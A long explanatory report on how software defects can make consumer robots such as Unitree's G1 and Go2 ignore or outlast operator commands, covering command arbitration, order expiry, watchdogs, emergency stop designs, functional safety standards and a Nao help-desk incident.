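# When a Consumer Robot Stops Obeying: Software Defects, Diagnosis and Correction

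## How a consumer robot takes orders, and what losing control means

A consumer robot is a machine sold to the public that senses its surroundings and moves by itself or by remote command. Examples include robot vacuums, lawn mowers, camera drones, robot dogs and, more recently, small humanoids. The operator is the person entitled to command the robot at a given moment, by button, handset, phone app or voice. Every order travels from the operator to the motors through the command path, a chain of devices and programs. Much of that chain is firmware, the software stored in the robot that runs its processors, motor drivers and sensors.

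Controllability is the operator's ability to start, change and stop the robot's motion within a known time. The operator can lose it because of a flat battery, a stripped gear or a bug, which is an error that makes software depart from what its designers specified. A bug is harder to spot than the other two because the rest of the machine keeps working.

### A stop command, from thumb to joint

Suppose an operator is walking a G1, a small humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, across a room and wants it to stop. The G1 is a good example because Unitree publishes a developer guide and Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and mapped the programs running inside it.

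The handset or phone turns a thumb movement into a short digital message and, for a joystick, keeps sending new ones. The guide to MagicLab's *High-Level Motion Control Service*, the programming interface of another humanoid, recommends 20 joystick messages a second, so losing one matters little because the next follows within 50 milliseconds. The command gets through only if the handset registers the press, belongs to that robot and is close enough. Unitree offered an emergency-brake remote for the Go1, an older robot dog. Each remote was bound to a single robot, and Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021) instructs users to operate it within 10 metres, with no obstruction or electromagnetic interference.

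According to Unitree's *System architecture diagram*, the G1's phone app sends motion commands by radio using WebRTC, a technology that web browsers use for video calls, while Bluetooth serves mainly for network set-up and security checks. The same WebRTC channel carries video, sound and range-sensor data, so a stop order shares it with much larger data streams. The physical handset's input arrives by a different route, and Unitree lists its raw data as a 40-byte field in the robot's low-level status message, next to the joint angles and motor temperatures.

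The message then reaches the robot's computers, where Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services running under a version of Linux adapted for time-critical work. A supervising program starts them in a fixed order, with the network and update services first and the motion services in the last group. The motion services include the main motion controller, a program that switches between modes, and a state estimator, which works out from sensor readings how the body is moving.

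In Unitree's *High-level motion service interface*, a walking order consists of three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn), and the function StopMove just sets the speed command to zero. A walking order also expires after one second unless a new one arrives or a programmer has switched on a continuous mode, which Unitree advises using with caution. On its fastest running setting, 3 metres a second, the G1 can travel about three metres in that second.

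The function returns zero when the call succeeds. A successful call to change mode, such as from walking to sitting, does not prove that the robot changed mode, because Unitree says the final switch depends on the controller's own logic. While the robot is moving, the controller blocks most changes, since switching in mid-stride could tip the robot over. Damping, which Unitree calls the "ultimate fallback", is always available. In this mode the joints resist movement, but nothing keeps the robot balanced.

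The motion controller has to turn "speed zero" into positions for the legs. On legged robots, this controller is often a learned policy, which means it learned how to turn sensor readings into movements from training, usually in simulation, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one for an open-source humanoid. The policy's network takes in the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of the joints, its own previous output and the speed the user has asked for. It outputs a target position for each joint 25 times a second. The user's order is one input among several, and the network contains no line such as "if stop, then stand". The policy learned to stand still at speed zero, which doesn't give the same kind of assurance as a written rule.

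A robot that has stopped travelling may also keep moving its feet. In the G1's balanced standing mode, the robot stops stepping when it is stable and the speed command is zero, and steps again only when necessary. With the continuous-gait setting on, it keeps stepping at zero speed.

How often the policy runs varies widely. Research policies ran at 50 Hz, or 50 times a second, on the G1 in *ExtremControl* (2026) and at 100 Hz on the larger Unitree H1 in *HWC-Loco* (2025). Unitree's built-in controller may run at another rate. Small hobby-grade hardware can be far slower. Poppy is an 83-centimetre humanoid with 3D-printed limbs. In *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026), its motion became choppy when it was sent target positions more than five times a second, although joint readings came back at nearly 100 Hz.

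The last electronic step is the motor driver, which sets the force of each motor. On the G1 a motor command carries five numbers: target position, target speed, extra torque, stiffness and damping. Unitree's sample program sends these commands 500 times a second, each batch with a checksum so that the receiver can detect a garbled message. *HiLo* (2025) gives the rule that turns such numbers into torque on the GR1, a humanoid from the company Fourier, in the simplified form its controller used:

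τ = K_P (q_target − q) − K_D q̇

Here τ is the torque, q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its current speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring with stiffness K_P, and the second slows it like a brake with strength K_D. The GR1 repeats this calculation 1,000 times a second.

The formula doesn't account for the target's age or source. *ExtremControl* ran its policy at 50 Hz and its joint controller at 1,000 Hz, so the joint controller computed about twenty torques from each target. If the next target never came, the controller would keep computing torques from the old one until another program intervened. Setting K_P to zero leaves only the braking term, which is roughly how damping works and why a legged robot in damping sinks to the floor.

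A robot vacuum or mower is easier to control than a robot that has to balance. Its motion controller sets wheel speeds, and on level ground the robot stands still when those speeds are zero.

If messages arrive at 20 Hz, the policy runs at 50 Hz and motor commands go out at 500 Hz, a stop command spends at most about 70 milliseconds waiting between steps. Radio delay and the time the body needs to slow down add to this. If a robot keeps walking for several seconds after a stop command, the cause is therefore something other than the normal waits between steps.

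### Other sources of commands

A consumer robot can usually take orders from more than its handset. The University of Melbourne's notes for users of Unitree's Go2 robot dog list four ways to trigger factory-programmed actions such as a jump or a dance: the app, the controller, voice commands and a small companion remote. One click of the companion remote can also put the robot into a mode in which it follows its owner and steers round obstacles by itself, according to Unitree's *Go2 Companion Remote Control User Manual* (2023). In that mode, an autonomous planner, a program that chooses the route, produces the speed orders that would otherwise come from the user's thumb.

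When the phone and robot cannot reach each other directly, Unitree's cloud server relays the G1's video and control traffic between them. The company also uses its cloud for over-the-air updates, which send new software to the robot over a network so the owner doesn't have to return it. An update can change how the robot responds to every later order.

Orders can also enter at a lower level. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), a workstation captured a person's movements and streamed them over Wi-Fi at 50 Hz to a learned policy on the robot, which turned them into joint commands. The stream carried only these movements, with no input from a joystick or stop button.

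When commands come from several sources, the software needs arbitration, a rule for choosing among them. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces*, written for the company's Daystar robot, describes a call that switches the drive on or off and includes a field for whether the command came from navigation or the joystick. MagicLab's humanoid suspends other motion services from the start of a trick until the robot is back in its balanced stand. An operator who presses a walking button during a trick will see no response, even though the software is working as designed. Once a developer puts the G1 into debugging mode, its built-in controller exits and the whole high-level service stops working, including the StopMove command.

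### When the orders stop coming

A robot may receive no commands because the operator is content with what it is doing or because the phone has died. Engineers distinguish these cases with a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that a link or program is still working, and a watchdog, a timer that resets or stops the machine when the expected signal does not arrive.

Boston Dynamics sells its robot dog Spot for professional use, but its public documentation shows the principle. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, every registered stop device must check in periodically, and the robot turns off motor power if one fails to do so. Wheeled robots from Husarion have a separate safety unit that stops the motor drivers when communication is lost.

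Designers choose the robot's safe state, the condition it should enter after a failure. For a wheeled robot, shutting off the motors is usually enough. A legged robot drops if it loses power suddenly, so Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers two kinds of stop, one that cuts power at once and one in which the robot first tries to halt and sit down. The response can also come in stages. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot logs the lost contact after 10 seconds, starts back along its route after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. All of these functions need some working part to carry them out. An independent stop works even if the main software has failed, but many stop buttons are not independent.

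### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, saying that a robot "has a fault", "makes an error" or "fails" means much the same thing. Engineers distinguish the three terms, mostly following the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is the event in which the service departs from what it should be. An error is a part of the system's internal state that can lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error.

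Suppose a programmer writes the routine for StopMove and sets forward speed and sideways speed to zero but forgets the rate of turn. The missing line is the fault. It can remain in the firmware for months without effect, because people usually stop a robot when it is walking straight. If an operator presses stop during a turn, the memory still holds a turning speed that should be zero, and that wrong value is the error. If a new walking order overwrites the value before the controller reads it, nobody notices. If the controller reads it first, the robot keeps turning on the spot after the stop order, which is the failure.

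Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the links in this chain. Activation leads from a fault to an error, propagation from an error to a failure, and causation from one part's failure to a fault in the next. In a machine built of many programs, one program's failure can cause a fault in another, as when the routine's failure to clear the value becomes a fault in the motion controller's input. An engineer who starts at the legs may have to trace back through several such links to find the root cause, the earliest cause whose removal would have prevented the failure.

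The missing line is also a systematic fault, a design or coding error present in every copy of the product. A random fault comes from wear or deterioration, such as a frayed cable or a corroded connector. Nobody can predict which unit will fail next, but a maker with enough units in the field can estimate the failure rate. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. Exchanging the robot for another with the same software version changes nothing, but one corrected version repairs every unit. A thousand robots that have run well for a year prove little about how the software will handle a condition that none of them has met. A systematic fault can still look random to the owner, because the conditions that trigger it may be rare.

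Learned policies fit this scheme less neatly. If a policy turns the robot the wrong way in one odd posture, no line of code is missing, and the training may have gone as its designers specified. The behaviour may then be a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The term does not imply intention or awareness.

### Four situations under one name

Unitree (2023) tells Go2 owners to learn the emergency braking method in case of "instability / loss of control". This is sensible advice, but the phrase is imprecise because it can refer to at least four different problems.

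- The robot ignores a command. The message may have been lost on the air, a defect may have swallowed it, or, as with MagicLab's tricks, the design may have held it back.
- The robot acts without a command. It starts to move with nobody at the controls, or carries on with an order that should have lapsed. A planner that someone left switched on can look the same to a bystander.
- The robot obeys someone not entitled to command it. Here the path from message to motor may work perfectly, and the weakness lies in who can get onto it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites public vulnerability records for Unitree products, among them a back door in the Go1 and a flaw that allows command injection over Bluetooth.
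- The robot obeys correctly and hurts someone or breaks something. A person stands too close when the operator orders a jump. The distributor behind MYBOTSHOP's *GO2 User Manual* warns that a rollover, done as ordered, can put the robot on its back and damage an arm mounted on it.

All four can look alike in a short video, but their remedies differ greatly. Correcting the code may fix the first two, while unauthorised access requires better authentication, and the jump requires a person-detecting sensor, a slower movement or a clearer warning. The operator has lost control to a malfunction only in the first two cases, and even then the robot may be working as its makers intended.

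News reports often say that a robot "overrode" its operator. The word is a useful way to say that some other value or program determined the robot's motion instead of the operator's order. It does not mean that the robot weighed the order and rejected it. "Ignores" and "obeys" likewise describe the effect of an order on the robot's motion and do not imply that the robot made a choice.

### What outsiders can know

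Evidence on these failures comes from published designs, reports and videos of incidents, formal investigations, collections of known bugs, laboratory experiments, update notes and the files of safety authorities. The most direct source would be the makers' own fault records. Unitree states that its cloud service collects operating data from the G1 for fault detection and statistics, and that the robot's update module uploads fault information, so such records exist on the company's servers.

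Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the software causes of a malfunction from the robot itself. Chi and colleagues describe the G1 and H1 as closed-source, and buyers of the G1's developer edition cannot access the computer that runs Unitree's motion program. Mayoral-Vilches had to extract the file system from a robot to list its services, and he found the configuration files protected by two layers of encryption. Makers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep a list of their product's malfunctions private. For most incidents, then, outsiders have to infer what the code did from the robot's visible behavior and the behavior described in its manual.

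## Design analysis: how a defect can defeat the operator's commands

Outsiders who cannot read a robot's code can still analyse its design. They start from how the command path should work, suppose a defect at one point and trace its effects to the motors. This shows which failures are possible and what would prevent them, but not how often they happen, which depends on how many robots carry the defect and how often the conditions that trigger it arise in use. Bug records and tests give better evidence on frequency. Design analysis also cannot establish what went wrong in a particular incident, such as the one with a robot in Beijing in 2026, because different defects can produce the same movements.

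A defect can defeat the operator's command in at least six ways, and they call for different safeguards.

### The wrong source wins

A robot that takes commands from a handset, an app and its own planner needs arbitration, a way to choose which commands to follow. Makers of consumer robots seldom publish their methods, but ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of open-source robot software, includes small programs that do this. Each one receives speed commands from several sources and passes on those from one source at a time. In the example settings of ROS Index's *twist mux controller*, manual commands have a priority of 100, and both manual and autonomous commands expire after 0.2 seconds. STRANDS's *Scitos cmd vel mux*, from a robotics research project, ranks the joystick above a web page, the web page above the navigation software, and all of these above any program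 that was not written with arbitration in mind. The joystick takes over as soon as the user presses the dead-man's switch, a button that works only while held down.

Suppose the planner is driving a robot to the kitchen when the operator pulls the joystick back. The arbitration program compares the priorities of the two sources, forwards the joystick's commands and discards the planner's until the operator lets go.

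One wrong number can reverse this. The priorities usually sit in a settings file, and with ROS Index's *yocs cmd vel mux* a user can reload that file while the robot is running. If a developer types 10 instead of 100 for the joystick and the planner is set to 50, the robot follows the planner whenever the two disagree. The joystick still works while the planner is idle, which is probably how the developer tested it. The owner discovers the defect when the robot does not respond to the joystick while navigating by itself. According to the change log in ROS Index's *twist_mux*, a February 2026 release added warnings about priority settings, which suggests that the maintainers consider a bad setting a realistic mistake.

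A robot can also lack arbitration. On ROS Answers, a forum for ROS developers, one contributor compared two ways to keep several well-behaved programs from commanding the same robot at once. One is a lock that programs take, first come, first served, before sending commands, which works only if every program respects it. The other is an intermediate program that ranks the sources of commands. First come, first served works poorly for a stop command, because the operator usually presses stop after another program has started the movement.

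Designers can protect the operator's stop command by giving it the highest priority, keeping that setting out of files that people edit for other reasons, and testing every pair of command sources together instead of testing each source alone.

### An old order that never expires

Priority determines which source wins, but the arbitration program also needs a rule for how long an order remains valid. The following pseudocode shows one pass through an arbitration loop, first without an expiry time and then with one. The program repeats this pass many times a second.

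```
sources = [handset, planner]        # highest priority first

# Without an expiry time
for each source in sources:
    if source has ever sent a command:
        send its last command to the motors
        end this pass

# With an expiry time
for each source in sources:
    if source sent a command less than 0.2 s ago:
        send its last command to the motors
        end this pass
send "speed zero" to the motors     # no source had a fresh command
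```

If the operator's phone dies while the robot is moving forward at half a metre a second, the version without an expiry time resends the phone's last command on every pass, so the robot keeps going until it hits something or its battery runs down. The planner cannot take over because the dead phone still has the highest priority. With the expiry time, the command lapses after 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 10 centimetres.

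The expiry time creates another problem if a stop is just an order for speed zero, because the stop then expires like any other order. An operator who taps stop once will see the robot pause for 0.2 seconds and then drive on, even though the program is working as written, because the planner's next order is now the most recent one. This is why twist_mux also has locks, which block everything a source sends. A stop that sets a lock holds until somebody releases the lock.

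Old orders can also get past an expiry check. Some arbitration programs treat an expiry time of zero as "never expires". A relay program between the phone and the controller may store the latest order and resend it 50 times a second, so each copy looks new on arrival. A poor radio link may deliver a batch of orders together, several seconds late. In all these cases the robot moves smoothly in a direction someone once asked for, so a bystander is unlikely to suspect a defect.

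Designers can prevent most of this by having the operator's device number or time-stamp each order, and having the last program before the motors check that number or time. A copied order then carries an old number or time, so the robot can reject it. Unitree's one-second limit on G1 walking orders is a safeguard of this type, but programmers can remove it by switching on continuous mode.

### A frozen program with the motors still on

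A program freezes when it enters a loop it cannot leave or waits for a message that never comes. Each motor driver, however, keeps carrying out the last instruction it received. A wheel set to hold a speed keeps turning, and a joint set to hold a position stays rigid, so a legged robot caught in mid-stride falls over with its motors still pushing.

The usual safeguard is a watchdog that brakes the motors or cuts their power when the control program's heartbeat stops.

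In a hypothetical example of the delay's effect, a robot's limb is moving at 2 metres per second when the control program freezes just after a heartbeat. The watchdog has a limit of 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the limb by 10 metres per second every second.

Distance before braking: 2 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.4 m

Distance during braking: (2 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 10 m/s²) = 0.2 m

The limb travels 0.6 metres after the freeze, roughly the length of an adult's arm, and two thirds of that distance comes from the waiting time. Changing one quantity at a time gives these results:

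| Change to the example | Before braking | During braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m |
| Watchdog limit of 0.1 s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Limb speed of 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m |

Lowering the speed helps most, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Shortening the watchdog limit also helps, but a busy computer sometimes delivers a heartbeat late, and a very short limit turns every such delay into an emergency stop. An emergency stop is a nuisance on a robot vacuum but may cause a robot that has to balance to fall.

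All of these figures assume that the watchdog runs. Many watchdogs are programs with a rule such as "every 10 milliseconds, check the time since the last heartbeat, and if it exceeds 0.2 seconds, stop the motors". If this program shares a processor with the control program and the whole processor locks up, the next check never happens, and the limb continues past 0.6 metres until it reaches the end of its range or hits something. A software watchdog on the same processor can catch one program that has frozen while the rest keep running, but it can't catch a freeze of the whole processor.

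A watchdog that covers this case needs its own clock and its own connection to the motors. A common design is a small circuit that counts down steadily and that the control program has to keep resetting. If the count reaches zero, the circuit switches off the motor drivers without relying on the main computer.

Two further mistakes can defeat even a separate watchdog circuit. If the heartbeat comes from a different program than the one that controls the motors, it can continue after the control program has frozen. And if the watchdog restarts the computer without switching off the motor drivers, the drivers may keep following their last instruction until the computer is running again.

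### A false reading that the controller keeps correcting

The torque rule given earlier for the GR1 humanoid, τ = K_P (q_target − q) − K_D q̇, depends on an accurate reading of the joint angle q.

Suppose a joint has a stiffness K_P of 100 newton-metres per radian, a target angle of 0.5 radians and a present angle of 0.3 radians. Without the braking term, the controller applies 100 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 20 newton-metres. The torque falls as the joint approaches the target, to 10 newton-metres at 0.4 radians and zero at 0.5 radians.

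Suppose the program that reads the angle sensor crashes and leaves its last reading, 0.3, in memory. This value stays the same as the joint moves, so the controller keeps applying 20 newton-metres. If the controller calculates speed from the same stored angle, it gets zero, so the braking term fails too. The joint then accelerates past its target until it hits its end stop, and keeps pushing against it.

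Balance can fail in the same way. If a tilt reading sticks at three degrees forward, the controller makes the robot step forward to prevent a fall that isn't happening. The step doesn't change the reading, so the controller commands another. A stop order may reach the controller and still have no visible effect, because the controller is already using the false reading to keep the robot standing still. To a bystander, the robot seems to charge or thrash. Tech Briefs' *safety in motion setting the standard for humanoid robots* names sensor and motor malfunctions as a possible source of uncontrolled movement in humanoids.

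A sign error, a wrong calibration value or an old number left in memory produces the same motion as a broken sensor, even when the sensor works. To guard against both hardware and software faults, the software can compare two sensors that should agree, check that a reading changes when the motor pushes, and switch the motor off if a high torque lasts too long without result. These checks belong outside the control loop, because the loop cannot distinguish a false number from a correct one.

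### The wrong mode or the wrong policy

A command's effect depends on the robot's mode. The same push of a joystick can set a walking speed in one mode and have no effect in another. Normally, the operator chooses a mode, and the controller checks that the change is safe, switches, and reports the new mode to the app.

The defect is a mismatch between programs' records of which mode is active. On the G1, a successful call to change modes doesn't guarantee that the mode has changed. An app that treats the call as a completed change may show "walking" while the robot is still following its owner autonomously. The operator's steering commands then go to a function that isn't running. The robot seems to have a plan of its own because the planner is still choosing the route.

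The problem is harder to see in learned policies. Suppose an update changes the order of a policy's inputs, so that the requested speed arrives where part of the direction of gravity should be. The network's inputs have no labels, and it cannot detect the swap. It still produces joint targets, and the robot falls, or starts walking even though the commanded speed is zero. Loading a policy trained for a different leg length, or for a robot without a heavy arm on its back, can have a similar but milder effect.

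Software can prevent swapped inputs by comparing the version numbers in the policy and the controller before it allows power to the motors. The app should display the mode that the controller reports, not the one the operator last requested. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, proposes a broader safeguard, in which a robot switches to a fallback safe state if it enters a state or surroundings where its maker has not shown it to be stable. The report also warns that as controllers become more complex, for example by using learned policies, it becomes harder to understand what risk the robot poses and which protective measures are appropriate.

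### A stop button that depends on the failed software

A stop button in a phone app works only if every program in the command path is working. If the motion controller has frozen, the stop message will sit unread in a queue even if the rest of the path works, and pressing the button again will not help.

A physical button can have the same weakness. A red button on the robot's back looks as if it cuts the power directly, but it may only send a signal to the main computer. Ordinary testing does not reveal the difference, because the button works whenever the software does. To find out, a tester has to freeze the main computer and then press the button.

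An independent stop needs a shorter path to the motors. The simplest is a switch that cuts the current to them. For a stop at a distance, a separate radio receiver can hold the motor circuit closed only while it keeps receiving a signal, so that a flat battery in the remote also stops the robot. On larger machines, designers may use a safety protocol on the network that already connects the parts. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit uses FailSafe over EtherCAT, which carries safety messages over the industrial network EtherCAT. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that the newer Digit 5 has an independent safety control unit. Digit is built on an industrial budget, so a household robot may have nothing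 similar.

### Whether to cut the power of a robot that balances

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop is uncontrolled and cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop is controlled and cuts power only after the motors have halted the machine. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards.

The choice matters most for humanoids and robot dogs, which fall without power, and engineers disagree about what their stop button should do.

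An uncontrolled stop uses a switch to cut power to the motors, without involving any software. It is therefore the only stop that works despite a frozen processor, a false sensor reading or a wrong policy. It also leaves the robot in a state anyone can recognise, lying on the floor with its motors off. Its defenders can add that operators often press the button because the software is misbehaving, which makes that software a poor choice for managing the stop.

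The opposing argument is that the fall itself is dangerous. Prather and Keller's study group counted more than 160 humanoid models and found an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms. Nearly all had hard outer shells. If the centre of mass of a robot this heavy drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 520 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight falling more than 10 metres. According to the report, a collapsing robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Most safety standards also prohibit a stop from introducing new hazards, according to the report, and a humanoid that loses power in mid-step breaks this rule almost by definition.

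Agility chose the controlled stop for Digit. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the emergency switch, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle halt without falling. The company has added intermediate responses to Digit 5, which can slow down, stand still, sit or switch off its motors, depending on how near a person is. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the system chooses among several countermeasures according to the kind of human presence it detects. Sitting makes sense for a 129-kilogram machine because it leaves the robot less far to fall.

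The weakness of this approach is that so much has to keep working. Prather and Keller point out that keeping or recovering balance takes sensing, an internal model of the body, motion planning and control, so all of these become part of the safety system. The movements that save the robot from a fall, such as a recoil or a swinging arm, can also hit someone. When the group reported in September 2025, no standard method existed for testing whether a balancing function was good enough to count as a safety function.

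Whether the stop button should trigger a controlled stop or cut the power depends largely on why someone presses it. If a child has run in front of a working robot, a controlled stop is better, because the software works and the main danger is that the robot would fall if it lost power. If the robot is thrashing about, cutting the power is better, because the software may be faulty. The same button has to work in both cases, and the person pressing it has no time to choose between the two kinds of stop.

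A design can combine the two. A separate unit with its own clock could give the main software one second to halt and crouch, and then cut the power whatever the software has done. If the unit also monitors the heartbeat, it can cut the power immediately when the controller has plainly frozen. The time limit is essential because, if the unit waited for the robot to come to rest, a controller that never stopped the robot would keep the motors powered indefinitely. The robot may still fall occasionally, so its surroundings matter too. Prather and Keller suggest, as one illustration, keeping people outside a circle whose radius equals the robot's height, adjusted for its speed, and choosing postures from which it would fall away from anyone nearby. For a robot of average height, that circle is about 3.3 metres across, which would fit in a warehouse but not in many living rooms.

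### What a performance level measures

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when needed. Its basic unit is the safety function, which detects a dangerous condition and responds to it. Examples include an emergency stop and a watchdog that cuts motor power.

ISO 13849, a machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades safety functions by performance level, from a, the least demanding, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act, as when the contacts of a stop relay weld together, even if nobody notices for months. If the relay instead opens by itself, the failure is a nuisance but a safe one. IEC 61508, a more general standard, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels.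 According to Prather and Keller, the main safety functions of an industrial robot typically have to reach performance level d and meet requirements on how the hardware is arranged. This corresponds to IEC safety integrity level 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of one, meaning the function still works after any single part fails.

A low failure rate per robot can still produce many failures across a fleet. If a maker has sold 100,000 robots that each run for 500 hours a year, and the stop function has one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would average 50 dangerous failures a year.

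100,000 robots × 500 hours = 50 million hours a year

50 million hours × 1 failure per million hours = 50 dangerous failures a year

A single owner has about a one in 2,000 chance of such a failure in a given year, while the maker should expect about 50 a year, or roughly one a week. Each failure leaves a robot whose stop function would not work if someone needed it, but does not necessarily cause an injury.

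The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million, against about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which are mainly for professional use. With the same invented hours and failure rate, the consumer robots sold that year would have about 17,000 dangerous failures annually, and the humanoids three or four. However, most of the consumer robots are too small to do much harm, so the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of injuries.

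The failure rate per hour describes random hardware faults. Engineers measure how often relays and transistors fail and use this to calculate how often the whole stop function will fail. Adding a second relay sharply lowers the calculated rate, because both relays have to fail before the function is lost.

A coding error behaves differently. For example, an error might make the robot ignore a stop command if the operator presses the button during a turn while the battery is below 10 per cent. The failure rate would then depend on how often owners try to stop the robot under those conditions, which no component test can measure. A second processor running the same program would make the same mistake at the same moment. An update could also put the error into all 100,000 robots overnight, so the number of failures might jump from none to thousands without any part having aged.

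Prather and Keller explain that IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 pair the failure rate with requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which include coding errors. In practice, these requirements cover how people write, review, test and document the software, and a higher level requires stricter work. If a maker advertises a stop function at performance level d, the buyer learns how rarely its hardware should fail and how carefully the maker should have developed its software, but not how likely the code is to contain an error.

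A maker could try to measure the software's rate of dangerous failures by running the robots. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, it would have to run them for a total of about three million hours without a dangerous failure. At 500 hours a year per robot, that means running 6,000 robots for a year. The result would apply only to the software version tested and the conditions those robots met, so a maker that updates the software every month would have to restart the test before finishing it.

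The scale suits balance even less well, because a robot can fall while all its hardware and software work as designed. Prather and Keller argue that success rates in defined tasks describe this risk better than failures per hour. They point to the car industry, which uses ISO 26262 to analyse malfunctions and ISO 21448 to analyse cases where a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

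Makers are nevertheless using the existing standards because they have few alternatives. Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety* reports that Agility and the chip company Nvidia will use Nvidia's inspection laboratory to check Digit's safety software against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. Nvidia also supplies the computer that runs Digit's human detection, so the check is not independent.

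### Which standards cover a household robot in late 2026

The standard closest to most consumer robots is ISO 13482. DIN's *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body, lists the 2014 edition as covering personal care robots and its planned successor as covering service robots. The successor includes personal and commercial uses but not industrial or medical ones. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the successor, sets no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft was registered for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In mid-June 2026 ISO still listed it at that stage, and the 2014 edition had not yet been replaced.

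The existing edition offers little guidance on balance. It requires the designer to minimise the danger of overturning or falling after a failure or foreseeable misuse, and refers to wheelchair standards for methods. Prather and Keller object that these standards do not deal with a machine that balances itself and changes its footing as it moves. The summary of the new edition mentions physical contact with people and functional safety, but not active balance.

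ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* shows a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. In September, TecnoAndroid reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that a vote among 89 member countries would follow.

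The draft does not cover household robots. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO lists robots for consumer or household use among those it leaves to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a small humanoid that its owner steers by handset in the living room is excluded on both grounds. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes consumer products from ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* acknowledges that humanoids make the distinction between industrial and domestic robots less clear, but the new standard that the company is helping to write covers only industrial robots.

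Battery-powered robotic lawnmowers have their own standard, IEC 60335-2-107, part of a series on household appliance safety. Safety rules are easier to write for mowers than for humanoids, because a mower on level ground is in a safe state once its wheels and blade have stopped.

Another international standard, published by September 2026, sets out tests for the movement of legged robots, including humanoids and robot dogs. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes tests on flat ground, stairs, slopes and obstacles. The results could help buyers compare robots, but a good score does not show that a robot will stop when its operator presses the stop button.

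Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards or with cybersecurity and software, the category that includes most of the defects described here.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract gives them force, as the EU Machinery Regulation can do for machinery standards. In China, the industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). One concerns ethical design, and the others include electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to begin these projects, so any requirements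 for a stop button are still undecided.

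## Incident reports: robots that stopped obeying in 2025 and 2026

Most public reports of a robot that stopped obeying start with a video and usually quote nobody who worked on the machine. The most useful account published in 2025 or 2026 instead comes from a researcher who looked after the robot and whose team found and fixed the defect, although the events date from 2019.

### Two Nao robots at a help desk

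David Porfirio, a robotics researcher, ran two Nao robots, humanoids about 58 centimetres tall, at the front desk of a university building for about a month. They answered visitors' questions about parking and directions, and moved their heads and arms as they talked. Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) recall in *Designing for Robot Wranglers* that after a few weeks, a rare defect in the gesture software began to recur. The conversation would freeze, but the arms kept moving until someone reset the robot by hand.

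A member of the team was usually close enough to do this quickly. One day the person in charge left for a meeting, nobody else was free, and the defect appeared while the robot was unsupervised for several hours. By the time someone came back, the robot's joints were overheating. The team reset the robot, let the joints cool and put it back to work without fixing the defect, because a failure only meant discarding some data. They needed several more days with the sensor logs to diagnose and patch the error.

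The robot carried on with a movement that should have ended with the conversation, so it was acting without a command. If all the software had frozen, the motor drivers would have held the arms in their last position, so some program must have kept producing new targets after the conversation stopped. A separate program that enforced a time limit on each gesture would probably have stopped the arms. Porfirio and colleagues do not describe the faulty code or what triggered it. They recount the incident seven years later to show how people decide between a quick reset and a proper repair.

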